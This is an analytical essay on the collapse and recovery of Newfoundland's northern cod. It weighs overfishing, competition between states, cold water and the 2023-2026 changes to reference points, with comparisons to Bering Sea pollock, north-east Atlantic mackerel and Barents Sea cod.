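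He is probably right about this, and it limits the third reading. By 1989 people could see that boats were taking too much and that the stock would decline if they went on. Nobody had found the collapse point or warned that three years of delay might be enough to reach it. But a minister did not have to foresee a collapse to follow the advice. The target rate was meant to leave a margin for what scientists did not know, and ministers used up that margin to protect jobs with each TAC they set from 1989 on.

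The government was still optimistic when it announced the two-year closure, and published a graph in which the spawning stock grew more than sixfold by 1994. Hutchings and colleagues calculate that this required growth of 126 to 200 per cent a year, while published research on northern cod suggested 9 to 19 per cent. At those slower rates, a sixfold increase would take between ten and twenty years.

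## Whether competition between states caused the collapses

Northern cod declined twice, first when fleets from many countries fished it and again, after a partial recovery, when Canada controlled the fishery almost alone. Competition between states explains the first decline well but the second poorly.

### How much of the cod collapse was foreign

In 1969 foreign fleets took 632,000 of the 748,000 tonnes of northern cod caught. Canada took the other 116,000 tonnes, less than half the average annual catch in the century before 1950, and those earlier catches had done the stock no obvious harm. If the foreign fleets had stayed away and Canada had fished as it did, the stock would almost certainly not have collapsed.

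In the 1980s, by contrast, fishing mortality would have been well above the target even without foreign boats. They took about 18 per cent of the catch from 1985 to 1988, according to figures from Harris and Emery that cover both sides of the 200-mile limit. Each fleet adds to total fishing mortality roughly in proportion to its catch. Harris's panel put the total at 0.45 or more, so without foreign fishing it would have been about 0.37 or more. That is nearly twice the target of 0.20, and still above the 0.30 that the panel wanted immediately.

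Foreign boats mattered more at the end. Emery puts Canada's 1991 catch at about 120,000 tonnes, and Canadian officials estimated that foreign boats took another 48,900 tonnes outside the limit. Canada's catch alone exceeded the 100,000 tonnes that matched the target rate, but foreign boats accounted for most of the excess.

The earlier foreign fishing also left Canada with a weaker stock. Schrank and Roy (2013), in *The Newfoundland Fishery and Economy Twenty Years after the Northern Cod Moratorium*, summarise an argument by Hutchings and Myers (1994) that past overfishing had left fewer age groups able to breed, and fewer fish in each. They also report that scientists still disagreed about how much cold water had contributed to the collapse. Still, the modelling that Hakai Magazine describes suggests that the stock could have recovered after Canada took it over.

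Fear of European boats probably made Canada fish only slightly harder, because most of the cod never crossed the limit. In Levhari and Mirman's model, with the same numbers as before, an owner who expects rivals to take 5 per cent of next year's fish leaves 45.1 per cent of the stock in the sea, compared with 47.5 per cent for a sole owner. The real effect was probably about that size. Resentment was another reason to fish harder. Harris's panel, which Emery quotes, thought Canada should seriously consider joining in the overfishing of the Nose and Tail. It reasoned that European boats were already catching every fish they could there, so Canadian boats could do no further damage and might make the European voyages unprofitable.

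Competition also continued inside Canada. According to Emery, fish processors appear to have lobbied the finance department and the treasury successfully, since officials there came to believe that inshore crews were getting too much of the catch. The fisheries department replied that the shares had hardly changed between 1977 and 1981. Unlike the foreign fleets, these rivals had a single minister who could set a limit for all of them. But a minister who faces competing claims can satisfy more of them by raising the total catch limit.

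Canada probably would not have stopped overfishing in time even without foreign rivals. Its own boats were fishing at well over the target rate, and its ministers cited jobs in Newfoundland as their reason for not cutting the catch further.

### When a sole owner would fish out a stock

Even an owner with no rivals can have a financial reason to destroy a stock. The mathematician Colin Clark showed this in *Profit Maximization and the Extinction of Animal Species* (1973). Fish left in the sea are an investment that grows as they breed. An owner who wants the most money will compare that growth with the discount rate, which is the yearly return available elsewhere. If every tonne of fish brings the same profit, and the stock follows the simple growth equation used earlier, the most profitable stock to keep is:

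stock kept = ½K(1 − δ/r)

Here δ is the discount rate, and the growth equation supplies the other two terms, the growth rate r and the largest possible stock K. The table compares the invented stock from before (r = 0.4) with one that grows much more slowly, with K set to 1,000.

| Discount rate | Stock kept if r = 0.4 | Stock kept if r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 500 |
| 5% | 438 | 250 |
| 10% | 375 | 0 |
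| 20% | 250 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 0 |

At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the owner of the slow-growing stock does best to catch every fish, sell the catch and invest the money. Knowing exactly how the stock grows would not change that decision.

Clark's result also requires that the last fish still be worth catching. In many fisheries, fish cost more to find as they become scarce, so a profit-seeking owner stops fishing before the stock is gone. This protected northern cod less, because the remaining fish gathered in dense groups that trawler crews kept finding.

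Competition between states has much the same effect on a fishery as impatience. In the version of Levhari and Mirman's model that can end in extinction, competition between two countries does exactly as much harm as doubling a sole owner's discount rate, because each doubles the natural growth the stock needs to survive.

Clark's reasoning helps explain the Canadian government's choices, although his theorem does not apply directly because the government was not trying to maximise profit. At the growth rates that Hutchings and colleagues cite, a tonne of cod left in the sea in 1989 would have become at most about 1.2 tonnes a year later. A company with a loan to repay, or a minister with a plant about to close, could easily prefer to take the tonne immediately.

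### Pollock in the Donut Hole

The central Bering Sea comes closer to a pure case of rivalry between states. The Donut Hole is a pocket of international water between the 200-mile zones of the United States and Russia, and makes up about 8 per cent of the Bering Sea. Pollock, a relative of cod, migrated through it, and nobody regulated the catch there. Dunlap (1994), in *A Pollock-Fishing Agreement for the Central Bering Sea*, explains that foreign boats moved in partly because the two coastal states were reserving their waters for their own fleets. The main foreign fishing nations were Japan, South Korea, Poland and China.

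The table gives pollock catches in thousands of tonnes, from NOAA Fisheries' *Report of the 28th Annual Conference of the Parties* (2024). Bogoslof Island and the eastern shelf are in American waters. Much of the pollock in the central basin is thought to spawn near Bogoslof.

| Year | Donut Hole | Bogoslof area | Eastern shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 363 | not listed | 1,140 |
| 1987 | 1,326 | 377 | 859 |
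| 1989 | 1,448 | 36 | 1,230 |
| 1990 | 917 | 152 | 1,455 |
| 1991 | 293 | 316 | 1,196 |
| 1992 | 10 | 0.2 | 1,390 |
| 1993 | 2 | 0.9 | 1,327 |

The Donut Hole catch fell by more than 99 per cent in three years. Governments began talks in February 1991, when the catch was already falling. In August 1992, when they had almost no catch left to give up, they agreed to stop fishing for two years from 1993.

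Foreign fleets shared this stock with other boats. In 1991 boats took more pollock from the Bogoslof area, where the United States set the rules, than from the Donut Hole. It is also uncertain whether fishing alone caused the decline. NOAA Fisheries' *Annual Conference on Convention on Pollock Resources* calls the resource "clearly over-exploited" between 1984 and 1994. However, a Russian scientist suggested at a later meeting that basin catches had fallen because the shelf stock was shrinking at the same time, and the participants reached no consensus, according to the NOAA Fisheries record.

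The six countries signed a convention in 1994 that avoids the opt-outs that had weakened the Newfoundland commissions. They set the yearly catch by consensus. If they fail to agree, a formula in the treaty sets it for them, based on an estimate of all the pollock in the basin:

- Below 1.67 million tonnes, nobody may fish.
- From 1.67 to 2 million tonnes, the limit is 130,000 tonnes.
- From 2 to 2.5 million tonnes, it is 190,000 tonnes.
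- Above that, the countries have to agree on a figure.

Under the convention, American and Russian institutions are supposed to agree on an estimate of the basin's pollock. If they cannot, the estimate comes from the American survey of the Bogoslof area, which is assumed to hold 60 per cent of the basin's pollock. Every boat must carry a satellite transmitter and an observer, from another country if possible. Inspectors from any member can board any member's boat, but only the boat's own country can prosecute. Dunlap identifies newcomers as the problem the convention could not solve, because it does not bind countries that never signed it.

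The fishery has never reopened, although it came close once. Yearly tables from NOAA Fisheries show the estimate doubling to 1.70 million tonnes in 1995, just above the trigger. The members held their first annual conference in November 1996, and that year's estimate was 970,000 tonnes. If the convention had been fully working a year earlier, its formula could have allowed a catch of 130,000 tonnes based on a single survey. The latest estimate, from 2020, is about 575,000 tonnes, roughly a third of the trigger. The members kept the catch limit at zero for 2024. By then the United States had suspended the Bogoslof survey because of limited funding and other priorities. Japan regretted the suspension because it hopes to fish there again.

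On the nearby eastern shelf, where a single government managed the same species, the catch fell from 1.49 million tonnes to 0.81 million between 2006 and 2009 as the stock shrank. The stock then grew until 2016. According to KUCB's *Federal fisheries managers hold Bering Sea pollock catch steady* (2025), the regional fishery council recommended a 2026 limit of 1.375 million tonnes, which is close to the largest catch ever taken from the Donut Hole. A government without rivals can therefore cut catches in time, though Canada did not.

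### What the 1995 UN agreement changed

The disputes off Newfoundland and in the Bering Sea had a common legal cause. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea required countries to cooperate over straddling stocks, which are fish populations that cross the 200-mile limit. But it gave nobody the power to enforce a rule on another country's boats in international waters.

Governments adopted the UN Fish Stocks Agreement in August 1995, a few months after the Turbot War. It added many of the rules that had been missing. Its members must apply the precautionary approach and set reference points for each stock. The rules inside and outside the 200-mile limit must be compatible, so that neither undermines the other. Only countries that join the regional fisheries organisation, or agree to follow its rules, may fish the stocks it regulates. Inspectors from one member can board another member's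 boats, and disputes can go to binding settlement.

In *¿Un Acto de Pirateria?*, a study of the turbot dispute, Revel (1996) finds that Canada and the European Union both got most of what they wanted from the talks, and warns that the fish would not be safe as long as any party could act alone. The UN Fish Stocks Agreement came into force in 2001, but it binds only the countries that join it and does not tell them how to divide a catch.

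### Mackerel and the fight over shares

The European Union, the United Kingdom, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland, Greenland and Russia all fish north-east Atlantic mackerel. Each year the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental scientific body, advises how much they can safely catch in total. The governments then set their own quotas, which add up to more than ICES advises. World Fishing reports that catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39 per cent over several years.

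While governments have not agreed how to divide the catch, each has a reason to keep its quota high, because a record of large catches supports its claim to a large share later. A government that cuts its quota alone leaves more fish for the others and may weaken its own claim.

For 2025, ICES advised a mackerel catch of no more than 576,958 tonnes. The campaign group Blue Marine Foundation, citing ICES figures in *Mackerel fishing should be cut by 70% to prevent stock collapse*, put the expected catch at 755,143 tonnes. ICES then found that the spawning stock had fallen below its limit reference point, and cut its advised catch for 2026 to 174,357 tonnes. WeAreAquaculture's *Looming mackerel crisis in North-East Atlantic as fishing states reject scientific advice* reports that most members of the regional fisheries commission rejected a limit in line with that advice.

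In December 2025 the United Kingdom, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland made their own mackerel deal for 2026. The UK government's *Agreed record of fisheries consultations* sets the total catch at 299,010 tonnes, 71 per cent above the scientific advice, and gives the four 79.45 per cent of it. That left about 61,000 tonnes for everyone else, but Russia alone set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes. The European Union based its provisional quota on the advice. Its fishing industry complained in Europêche's *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* (2025) that countries which had overfished were getting the better deal.

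The agreement did restrain the four states somewhat. The Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025) estimates that the coastal states' quotas would total about 107.5 per cent of the 299,010 tonnes, compared with almost 118 per cent without this and earlier deals. In August 2026 the regional commission also capped Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes. The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports that other members may not refuel Russian boats that exceed the cap or take fish from them at sea.

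*North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* (Jonassen, 2026) reports that ICES recommended a catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, more than double its advice for 2026, because the spawning stock was back above its precautionary limit. *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) describes the same advice as an 11 per cent cut. Both can be right if the cut is measured against the expected 2026 catch and boats were on course to catch about 395,000 tonnes that year, more than twice what ICES had advised.

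ICES had chosen 174,357 tonnes as the catch that would bring the spawning stock just up to its limit reference point in 2027. Boats apparently took far more, yet a year later the stock still looked to be above that point. Either the sea held more mackerel in 2025 than ICES had estimated, or more young fish joined the stock than it had expected. The governments that ignored the advice seem to have escaped the consequences this time, which may make the next warning easier to dismiss.

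### Cod in the Barents Sea

Norway and Russia share the cod of the Barents Sea, north of both countries, and have set a joint quota since the 1970s. They cut it from 300,000 tonnes in 1989 to 160,000 in 1990, the year Canada's minister refused to cut the Newfoundland quota below 199,000. By 1994 the Barents quota was 700,000 tonnes. Better management may not fully explain the contrast with Newfoundland. Schrank and Roy cite a review of both stocks by Lilly, Nakken and Brattey (2013), who found it very difficult to separate the effects of people from those of the environment.

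Newcomers have also tested this arrangement. Icelandic trawlers began fishing a pocket of international water in the Barents Sea in the 1990s, and in 1999 Norway and Russia gave Iceland a small quota in return for leaving those waters.

The two countries also agreed on a harvest control rule, a formula that turns the estimated size of the stock into an advised catch. The rule has stayed in use despite a serious break between them. ICES suspended Russia's participation in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Russia's withdrawal took effect on 9 December 2025. Norwegian and Russian scientists now assess the cod in a separate working group. As Howell, Aune and colleagues (2026) explain in *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026*, the group still uses the methods that ICES had approved and the agreed harvest rule, but its advice no longer counts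 as ICES advice.

The Northeast Arctic cod stock has shrunk for years because few young fish have joined it. The quota has fallen with it, from 1 million tonnes in 2013 to about 453,000 in 2024, 340,000 in 2025 and 285,000 in 2026. The 2025 and 2026 quotas were about 9 and 6 per cent above the scientific advice. For 2027 the scientists advise no more than 312,667 tonnes, the lowest advice since 2003 apart from the previous two years, according to the Institute of Marine Research's *Slight increase in advice for Northeast Arctic cod* (2026).

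That increase depends on a forecast. The current state of the stock would justify only 272,528 tonnes, but the rule allows more because the cod born in 2021 are about to reach a catchable size. Most of the groups born since then are weak. Howell and colleagues warn that any further quota above the advice could delay recovery or cause more decline.

The same two governments have done much worse with Greenland halibut. For 2025 the scientists advised a catch of 12,431 tonnes, the quota was 19,000, and boats caught an estimated 20,652, 66 per cent more than the advice. Howell and colleagues blame the stock's decline on a history of such excesses. Having only two rivals and a joint scientific group is evidently not enough to keep catches within the scientific advice.

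### Dividing the catch among boats

Competition between boats can be as fierce as competition between countries. Under a single total allowable catch (TAC), each crew has to hurry to catch fish before the others use up the limit. Catch shares, also called individual quotas, give each boat or company a fixed percentage of the TAC, which lets it fish when it likes and gain if the stock grows.

Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008), in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, examined records of 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003, of which 121 had adopted catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed in any year when its catch was below 10 per cent of its highest ever. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely as the rest to be in collapse. They estimated that if every fishery had adopted catch shares from 1970, about 9 per cent would have collapsed by 2003, instead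 of 27 per cent.

Governments did not choose those 121 fisheries at random. Many were in countries such as New Zealand, Iceland and Australia, which had good data and strong enforcement anyway. Costello and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing similar fisheries, but they could not measure everything that makes a government likely to adopt catch shares. Their measure of collapse is also crude because it is based on catch, which a strict TAC can reduce while the stock is recovering.

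Later research found smaller effects on the fish themselves. In *Can catch share fisheries better track management targets?*, Melnychuk and colleagues (2012) compared 345 stocks. Fishing was too heavy in 9 per cent of stocks with catch shares, 13 per cent of those with only an overall TAC, and 41 per cent of those where managers limited fishing effort instead. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a TAC at all. Catch shares kept catches closer to the TAC but had no detectable effect on the size of stocks. Region mattered more than any other factor they examined, which supports the objection about selection.

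Catch shares appear to slow the race to catch fish. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017), in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*, compared 39 American fisheries that adopted them with similar ones that did not, and found that crews with catch shares spread their fishing over a longer season.

In the northern cod fishery, Canada's trawler companies began trying out company allocations in the early 1980s, so they had less need to race one another during the decade before the closure. But the total allowable catch they were dividing was too high.

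### Which shared fisheries held

The table compares years in which scientists called for a large cut. It uses catches for mackerel, because the countries had no common limit, and TACs for the other stocks.

| Stock and year | Who decided | Cut advised | Cut made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Bering Sea pollock, 2022 | United States | 19% | 19% |
| Barents Sea cod, 2025 | Norway and Russia | 31% | 25% |
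| North-east Atlantic mackerel, 2026 | Seven parties, mostly separately | 77% | about 48% |
| Northern cod, 1989 | Canada | 53% | 12% |

The number of governments does not explain this order, since Canada decided alone and made the smallest cut. Even the mackerel countries made a larger cut, although their catch started well above the advice and ended further above it. This comparison uses single years from four fisheries, so it can suggest explanations but not confirm them.

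Among the fisheries that several countries share, agreement on how to divide the catch seems to matter most. Norway and Russia argue about the size of the quota but not about who gets what, so neither has to overfish to protect a claim. What happens when talks fail also matters. In the Donut Hole, the treaty sets the catch, which is zero if the stock is below the trigger. In the mackerel fishery, each government sets its own quota. Newcomers can upset either kind of arrangement, but Norway and Russia could deal with theirs more easily because most of the cod live inside their own zones.

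Canada had nearly all of these advantages after 1977, but it left little margin in its cod TACs. American managers usually set the pollock TAC well below the maximum that their scientists consider acceptable. When that maximum fell by 32 per cent in 2022, they could stay within it by cutting the TAC by 19 per cent. Canada set its cod TACs at about the most that its estimates would support, and people had built boats and plants that depended on the full catch.

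Rival states found it easier to agree not to fish when few fish were left or when fishing had not yet begun. Off Newfoundland and in the Donut Hole, they agreed to stop once there was little left to catch. In 2018 nine countries and the European Union agreed not to start commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean until they knew more about its fish. Ice had kept boats out of those waters, so no government had crews or plants there to protect. *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium* presents the agreement as a rare example of precaution in fisheries.

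## Whether cod crossed a threshold and whether the damage was permanent

Fisheries and Oceans Canada placed the northern cod stock in the healthy zone in 2026, so the damage was less permanent than it had looked for most of the previous thirty years. It is harder to say whether the stock crossed a threshold, because scientists still disagree about what killed the cod. Comparisons between northern cod and AI usually assume that the stock fell past a threshold and could not recover.

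### The speed of the fall

Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern (2J3KL) Atlantic Cod Assessment Framework* (2024) puts the decline in the early 1990s at more than 90 per cent. The real cod declined much faster than the invented stock, which took about eight and a half years to fall from 250,000 tonnes to nothing with boats catching 84,000 tonnes a year.

Recorded catches could explain much of the decline before the closure. By Emery's figures, boats took about 890,000 tonnes from 1988 to 1991, more than twice the weight of the spawning stock in 1988. This comparison is rough because young fish kept joining the stock and boats also caught cod too young to spawn. But the spawning stock kept shrinking after the closure and reached its lowest level in 1995, when boats had caught very little for more than two years.

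Fisheries and Oceans Canada attributes most of the deaths in those years to natural mortality, meaning deaths from causes other than fishing. It estimates that the natural mortality rate rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. Even without fishing, about a third of the fish die in a year at a rate of 0.4, and about 92 per cent die at 2.5. If the estimate is right, the 1992 closure came too late to save most of the cod then alive.

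### The case that fishing did it

Hutchings and Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing had emptied the northern grounds first and then the southern ones. Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman (1997), in *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, tested a rival explanation, that too few young fish had been joining the stocks. They studied six Canadian cod stocks that had collapsed by 1993. The fish that should have been doing most of the spawning when the stocks collapsed had been about as numerous when young as fish born in earlier years. A drop of 20 per cent would almost certainly have shown up in their data. So the stocks had produced enough young cod, but those fish had died too soon.

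Myers and his co-authors suspected that crews were throwing small cod back dead. Research surveys showed no decline in young fish from the early 1980s, but estimates based on catch records did. Discarding would explain the difference, because discarded fish never enter the records. It might also mean that the groups born in 1983 and 1984, which scientists in 1989 thought were very small, were larger than estimated.

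In all six stocks, young cod died faster when the estimated fishing mortality of adults was higher. That fits discarding, but the same pattern could also appear if cold or hunger killed both young and adult cod, because scientists who assumed a steady natural death rate would have counted some of the adult deaths as fishing deaths.

The same three scientists studied 20 cod stocks in *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* and found that fishing mortality had been very high in the years before the collapses, while juvenile survival had not been unusually low. *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, a 1996 paper by Hutchings, calls excessive fishing the "sole significant cause" of the northern cod collapse. In the tows it examined, the share that caught more than 500 kilograms of cod held steady at about 1.5 per cent until 1992, then fell to zero.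 Hutchings suggests that the stock contained a small, fixed number of dense groups, which drew in fish from the sparser areas around them. That would explain why trawler crews kept finding cod as the stock shrank.

### The case for cold water and hunger

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the sea off Newfoundland was close to the coldest on record. Capelin, the small fish that northern cod mainly eat, moved south and collapsed in 1991. Species with no commercial value moved too, which is hard to explain by cod fishing.

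Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, argue that the cod moved south. About 450,000 tonnes appeared there in the early 1990s, at four times the densities of the 1980s, as the northern grounds emptied. If boats had only fished out one local population after another, no large gathering of fish should have appeared in the south.

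The southern cod also resembled cod from farther north. Cod make antifreeze proteins that stop ice from growing in their blood, and cod from colder water make more of these proteins. Over 14 winters, the researchers kept cod caught near St. John's in tanks of seawater and took blood samples about once a month. In the early 1990s, these fish made as much antifreeze protein as cod from farther north. They also had as many vertebrae as the northern fish, which normally have more than southern ones.

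Fishing is still partly to blame in this account. Rose and colleagues think decades of heavy fishing had changed how the cod behaved, and that cold water and the loss of capelin then drove them south, where Canadian and foreign boats could catch them more easily. They describe general agreement that overfishing brought on the decline, though how much else was needed is disputed.

### Why catch records cannot settle it

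Scientists never observe most natural deaths. They estimate how many fish have disappeared, subtract the reported catch, and count the rest as natural deaths, including any catch that crews hide or throw overboard.

Suppose a group of 1,000 cod shrinks to 300 in a year. The total death rate is ln(1,000 ÷ 300), or about 1.20. Scientists divide this rate among the causes of death in proportion to the number of deaths from each.

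| What happened | Killed by boats | Died otherwise | Fishing mortality | Natural mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crews recorded everything they killed | 250 | 450 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Crews also discarded 200 fish | 450 | 250 | 0.77 | 0.43 |

Both rows use the same survey and catch records. They differ only in unrecorded discards, and that difference is enough to change the stock's main problem from starvation to overfishing.

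The department's model allows for some unreported catch by letting the true figure lie within a range, but that range came from discussions at past assessment meetings, and its accuracy is uncertain. The Fisheries and Oceans Canada framework cites Rose and Walters (2019), who think unreported landings could account for a large part of the supposed natural deaths, and Regular and others (2022), who attribute a large part to starvation. In the model, the deaths predicted from the scarcity of capelin peak in 1992 and explain some of the surge in deaths, but the estimated surge is much bigger than capelin alone would predict.

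A similar problem affects the cod of the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence, west of Newfoundland. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advisory Report 2023/035* (2023) concludes that part of the high natural mortality there is probably due to unrecorded fishing.

Unreported fishing of northern cod could have been very large while the trawlers were working, but it is hard to see how it killed most of the remaining fish in 1993 and 1994, after the fishery had closed. The surveys may have been overestimating the stock, so that fish which seemed to die after the closure had actually died years earlier. Otherwise, something besides fishing killed most of what was left of a stock that fishing had already made small.

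### A collapse point that moves

Fishing and the environment can act together even in the simple model of a fished stock. The table shows what happens to the invented stock if colder water or scarcer food lowers its growth rate (r) while boats keep taking 84,000 tonnes a year.

| Growth rate (r) | Largest yearly growth | Collapse point with a catch of 84 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.35 | 87.5 | 400 |
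| 0.30 | 75 | none: the stock falls from any size |

Weights are in thousands of tonnes. A stock of 350,000 tonnes is safe in the first row but doomed in the second, because the threshold has risen above it even though the stock has not shrunk.

Something like this probably happened to northern cod. The department estimates that the stock's surplus, the growth left over after natural deaths, stayed positive until the collapse and then dropped steeply between 1991 and 1995. No survey in the 1980s could have found a fixed collapse point, because the point depended on a cold spell that was not yet over. Heavy fishing had shrunk the stock, and a larger one might have survived the bad years. In this sense the cod did cross a threshold, but not one set by a single critical number of fish.

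### Whether small numbers held the cod back

Severe depensation would have created a different kind of threshold, a critical size below which a stock shrinks even without fishing. The collapse would then have been much harder to reverse.

The usual test relates the number of young fish to the spawning stock, S:

young fish = aS^c ÷ (1 + bS^c)

Researchers estimate a, b and c by fitting the curve to data. If c is 1, each spawner leaves more young as the stock shrinks, because the young face less competition. If c is above 1, each spawner leaves fewer young as a very small stock shrinks further. For instance, if c is 2, halving a very small stock cuts the number of young to about a quarter.

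Scientists fitted both versions to northern cod, using surveys of juveniles that covered the worst years of the 1990s, and found no clear support for a c above 1. Regular reports no obvious fall in the number of young per spawner, even at the lowest stock sizes on record. He infers that the stock has probably never been small enough to show depensation, and he does not take the result as proof that northern cod are immune to it.

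Other cod may be less resilient. The department's framework contrasts northern cod with the neighbouring stock off southern Newfoundland, for which it cites evidence of depensation from Perälä, Hutchings and Kuparinen (2022). Sguotti and colleagues (2019) found abrupt shifts in some Atlantic cod stocks, but changes in food or temperature can cause such shifts as well as a shortage of spawners.

Regular also finds no evidence that seals are keeping northern cod numbers low. Seals mainly affect juveniles, and when the department tried to measure their effect, it could not separate it from the effect of changes in the climate.

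Heavy fishing might also have changed the cod genetically. They began to mature at a younger age, and if fishing had bred that into them, the change could have lasted long after heavy fishing ended. But Regular cites a genome study by Pinsky and others (2021) that found no loss of genetic stability, so he expects the change to be reversible. He thinks the biggest obstacle to further growth is a lack of prey, especially capelin, which remain well below their old numbers.

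### Thirty-two years to a reopening

The stock stayed very low through the 1990s. More young fish survived from the mid-2000s onward, and the spawning stock grew quickly from 2010 to 2016 before levelling off. Since 2004, boats have taken less than about 5 per cent of the older fish each year.

The minister reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a total allowable catch (TAC) of 18,000 tonnes, and raised the TAC to 38,000 in 2025. In March 2026 the department's scientists estimated the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes (likely range 423,000 to 696,000), or 2.3 times the limit reference point, and gave it a 70 per cent chance of being in the healthy zone. In June, the Government of Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) announced a TAC of 59,000 tonnes and called the spawning stock the largest of any cod stock in the world.

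The sixfold growth that the government had expected within two years of the closure took about 34, measured from Emery's figures for 1992. (The methods have changed so much that this is only a rough comparison.)

For many people in Newfoundland the recovery came too late. In Forward (2026), *In cod we trust*, the president of the fishers' union recalls that the fish plant in her home town employed about 1,000 people before the closure and 200 after it reopened to process shrimp. She says the community never recovered. In 2025 the province sold $708 million of snow crab and $62 million of northern cod.

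### How the lines moved

The stock reached the healthy zone partly because the department lowered the zone's boundary. From 2010 to 2023, the limit reference point was the average spawning stock of the 1980s, the last period with reasonable numbers of young fish. In 2023 the department replaced it with its default rule, 40 per cent of the stock size that gives the largest sustainable catch.

Regular, who leads the assessment, had recommended the recruitment rule instead. The department chose the default because it also accounts for fish survival and growth. Regular objected that its result depends heavily on which years scientists average. In one version of the model, the choice of years changed the stock size used in the rule by about a million tonnes, which would move a limit set at 40 per cent of that size by about 400,000 tonnes.

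The table shows the effect of the change, with weights in thousands of tonnes. The limits are approximate and come from dividing each stock estimate by its published ratio to the limit.

| Estimate | Spawning stock | Limit reference point | Stock as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 stock, old model and rule | 411 | 790 | 0.52 |
| 2021 stock, new model and rule | 368 | 317 | 1.16 |
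| 2025 stock, as assessed in 2025 | 524 | 262 | 2.0 |
| 2026 stock, as assessed in 2026 | 542 | 238 | 2.28 |

From the first row to the last, the stock's standing relative to the limit improved more than fourfold. The spawning stock grew by a factor of about 1.3 and the limit fell by a factor of about 3.3, so most of the improvement on paper came from the lower limit. Fisheries and Oceans Canada warns in its 2026 assessment that the stock's status has tended to improve more with each assessment than the change in biomass supports.

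The limit kept falling after 2023 although the rule stayed the same, because the rule depends on how fast cod grow, mature and die. Cod now weigh less at each age than they did in 2015. If smaller fish lower the stock size that gives the largest catch, the limit falls too, and a stock can look healthier against that limit partly because its fish are smaller.

In September 2025 the department also set the upper line, where the healthy zone begins, at 80 per cent of the same stock size, which is always twice the limit. Oceans North's *New DFO definitions don’t mean Northern cod population is healthy* (2025) points out that the new upper line was about 270,000 tonnes below the *lower* line of a few years earlier. A stock that was once in the critical zone could now count as healthy without having grown.

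The 2026 assessment also left out all tagging data from 2020 onwards, a stopgap that probably made the cod stock look worse. Scientists tag some fish and use the tags that crews return to estimate how many fish boats are catching. Boats had been catching more cod, but the number of returned tags had not risen, and the scientists do not know why. The tags therefore implied lighter fishing than the surveys and catch records did. The model's estimates had kept shifting as each new year of data arrived, and leaving out the recent tagging data steadied them.

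The scientists dropped the more reassuring evidence, since lighter fishing with the same catch means a bigger stock. When two measures disagreed in the 1980s, their colleagues used the midpoint. The 2026 assessment also lowered the estimate of the 2025 spawning stock from 524,000 tonnes to 449,000. Growth since 2025 is therefore 21 per cent using the new estimate, or 3 per cent using the old one.

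### What critics and defenders disagree about

George Rose, who led the work on southward shifts, told a parliamentary committee after the reopening that the stock was in the cautious zone because the limit had been lowered, not because the stock had grown (openparliament.ca). He also offered a fair test of the new limit. If a stock above it is productive, he argued, this one should have had at least one or two years with an average number of young fish since 2016, and it had none. The department's latest figures are more favourable, putting the number of newborn cod since 2015 at about 80 per cent of the old average, but Rose doubts that counts of newborn fish are much use for predicting how many will survive to be caught.

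Oceana Canada (2025), a conservation group, calculated that under the old rule the stock would have been at only 86 per cent of its limit. Schijns (2025), writing for the same group in *Canada Needs a Reality Check on Northern Cod "Recovery"*, says the spawning stock was about half its 1954–1970 level. The group wants managers to rebuild the stock to roughly its old abundance.

The defenders think that goal is out of reach. Jake Rice, the department's former chief scientist, told Sustainable Fisheries UW, a University of Washington website, that changes in the ocean had greatly reduced how many cod the area could support even without fishing. He thinks no management plan could make the stock much larger under present conditions. Regular had preferred a different limit, but told the same site that the stock is above the level at which its productivity is seriously impaired. Carey Bonnell of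 Ocean Choice International, a fishing company, complained of a feeling about northern cod that "we need to protect ourselves from ourselves."

People who call the stock healthy often believe the old abundance is gone, while their critics think it can return. If Rice is right, part of the loss is permanent for practical purposes, but the cause is a changed ocean rather than a lack of spawners. The rapid growth reported for 2025, with capelin near their highest level since the collapse, suggests that the limit on the stock's size can rise again, though one good year is weak evidence.

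In *Turning the Tide* (2023), the fishers' union FFAW-Unifor welcomed the new limit and said it had campaigned for a change. The union's interest in a lower limit is a reason to look closely at the decision, but it does not make the new limit wrong. The old limit also had weaknesses, since it was based on a single decade and the model behind it went back only to 1983.

Oceans North (2026) accepted that the stock was rebuilding but wanted total removals held at the 2025 level of 42,867 tonnes, which includes recreational and other fishing as well as the commercial catch. It expected the 2026 decisions to raise the total by about 55 per cent, to roughly 66,000 tonnes. The table gives the department's projections for 2029 at three levels of removals.

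| Removals per year | Chance that the stock is smaller in 2029 than in 2026 | Chance that it is in the healthy zone | Chance that it is in the critical zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 79% | 1% |
| 42,867 tonnes | 36% | 68% | 3% |
| 64,301 tonnes | 44% | 60% | 5% |

A 5 per cent risk is small, but these projections assume that capelin stay at recent levels. Nobody directly measures the recreational catch, and the department had just opened that fishery seven days a week. The 2025 research survey was also incomplete.

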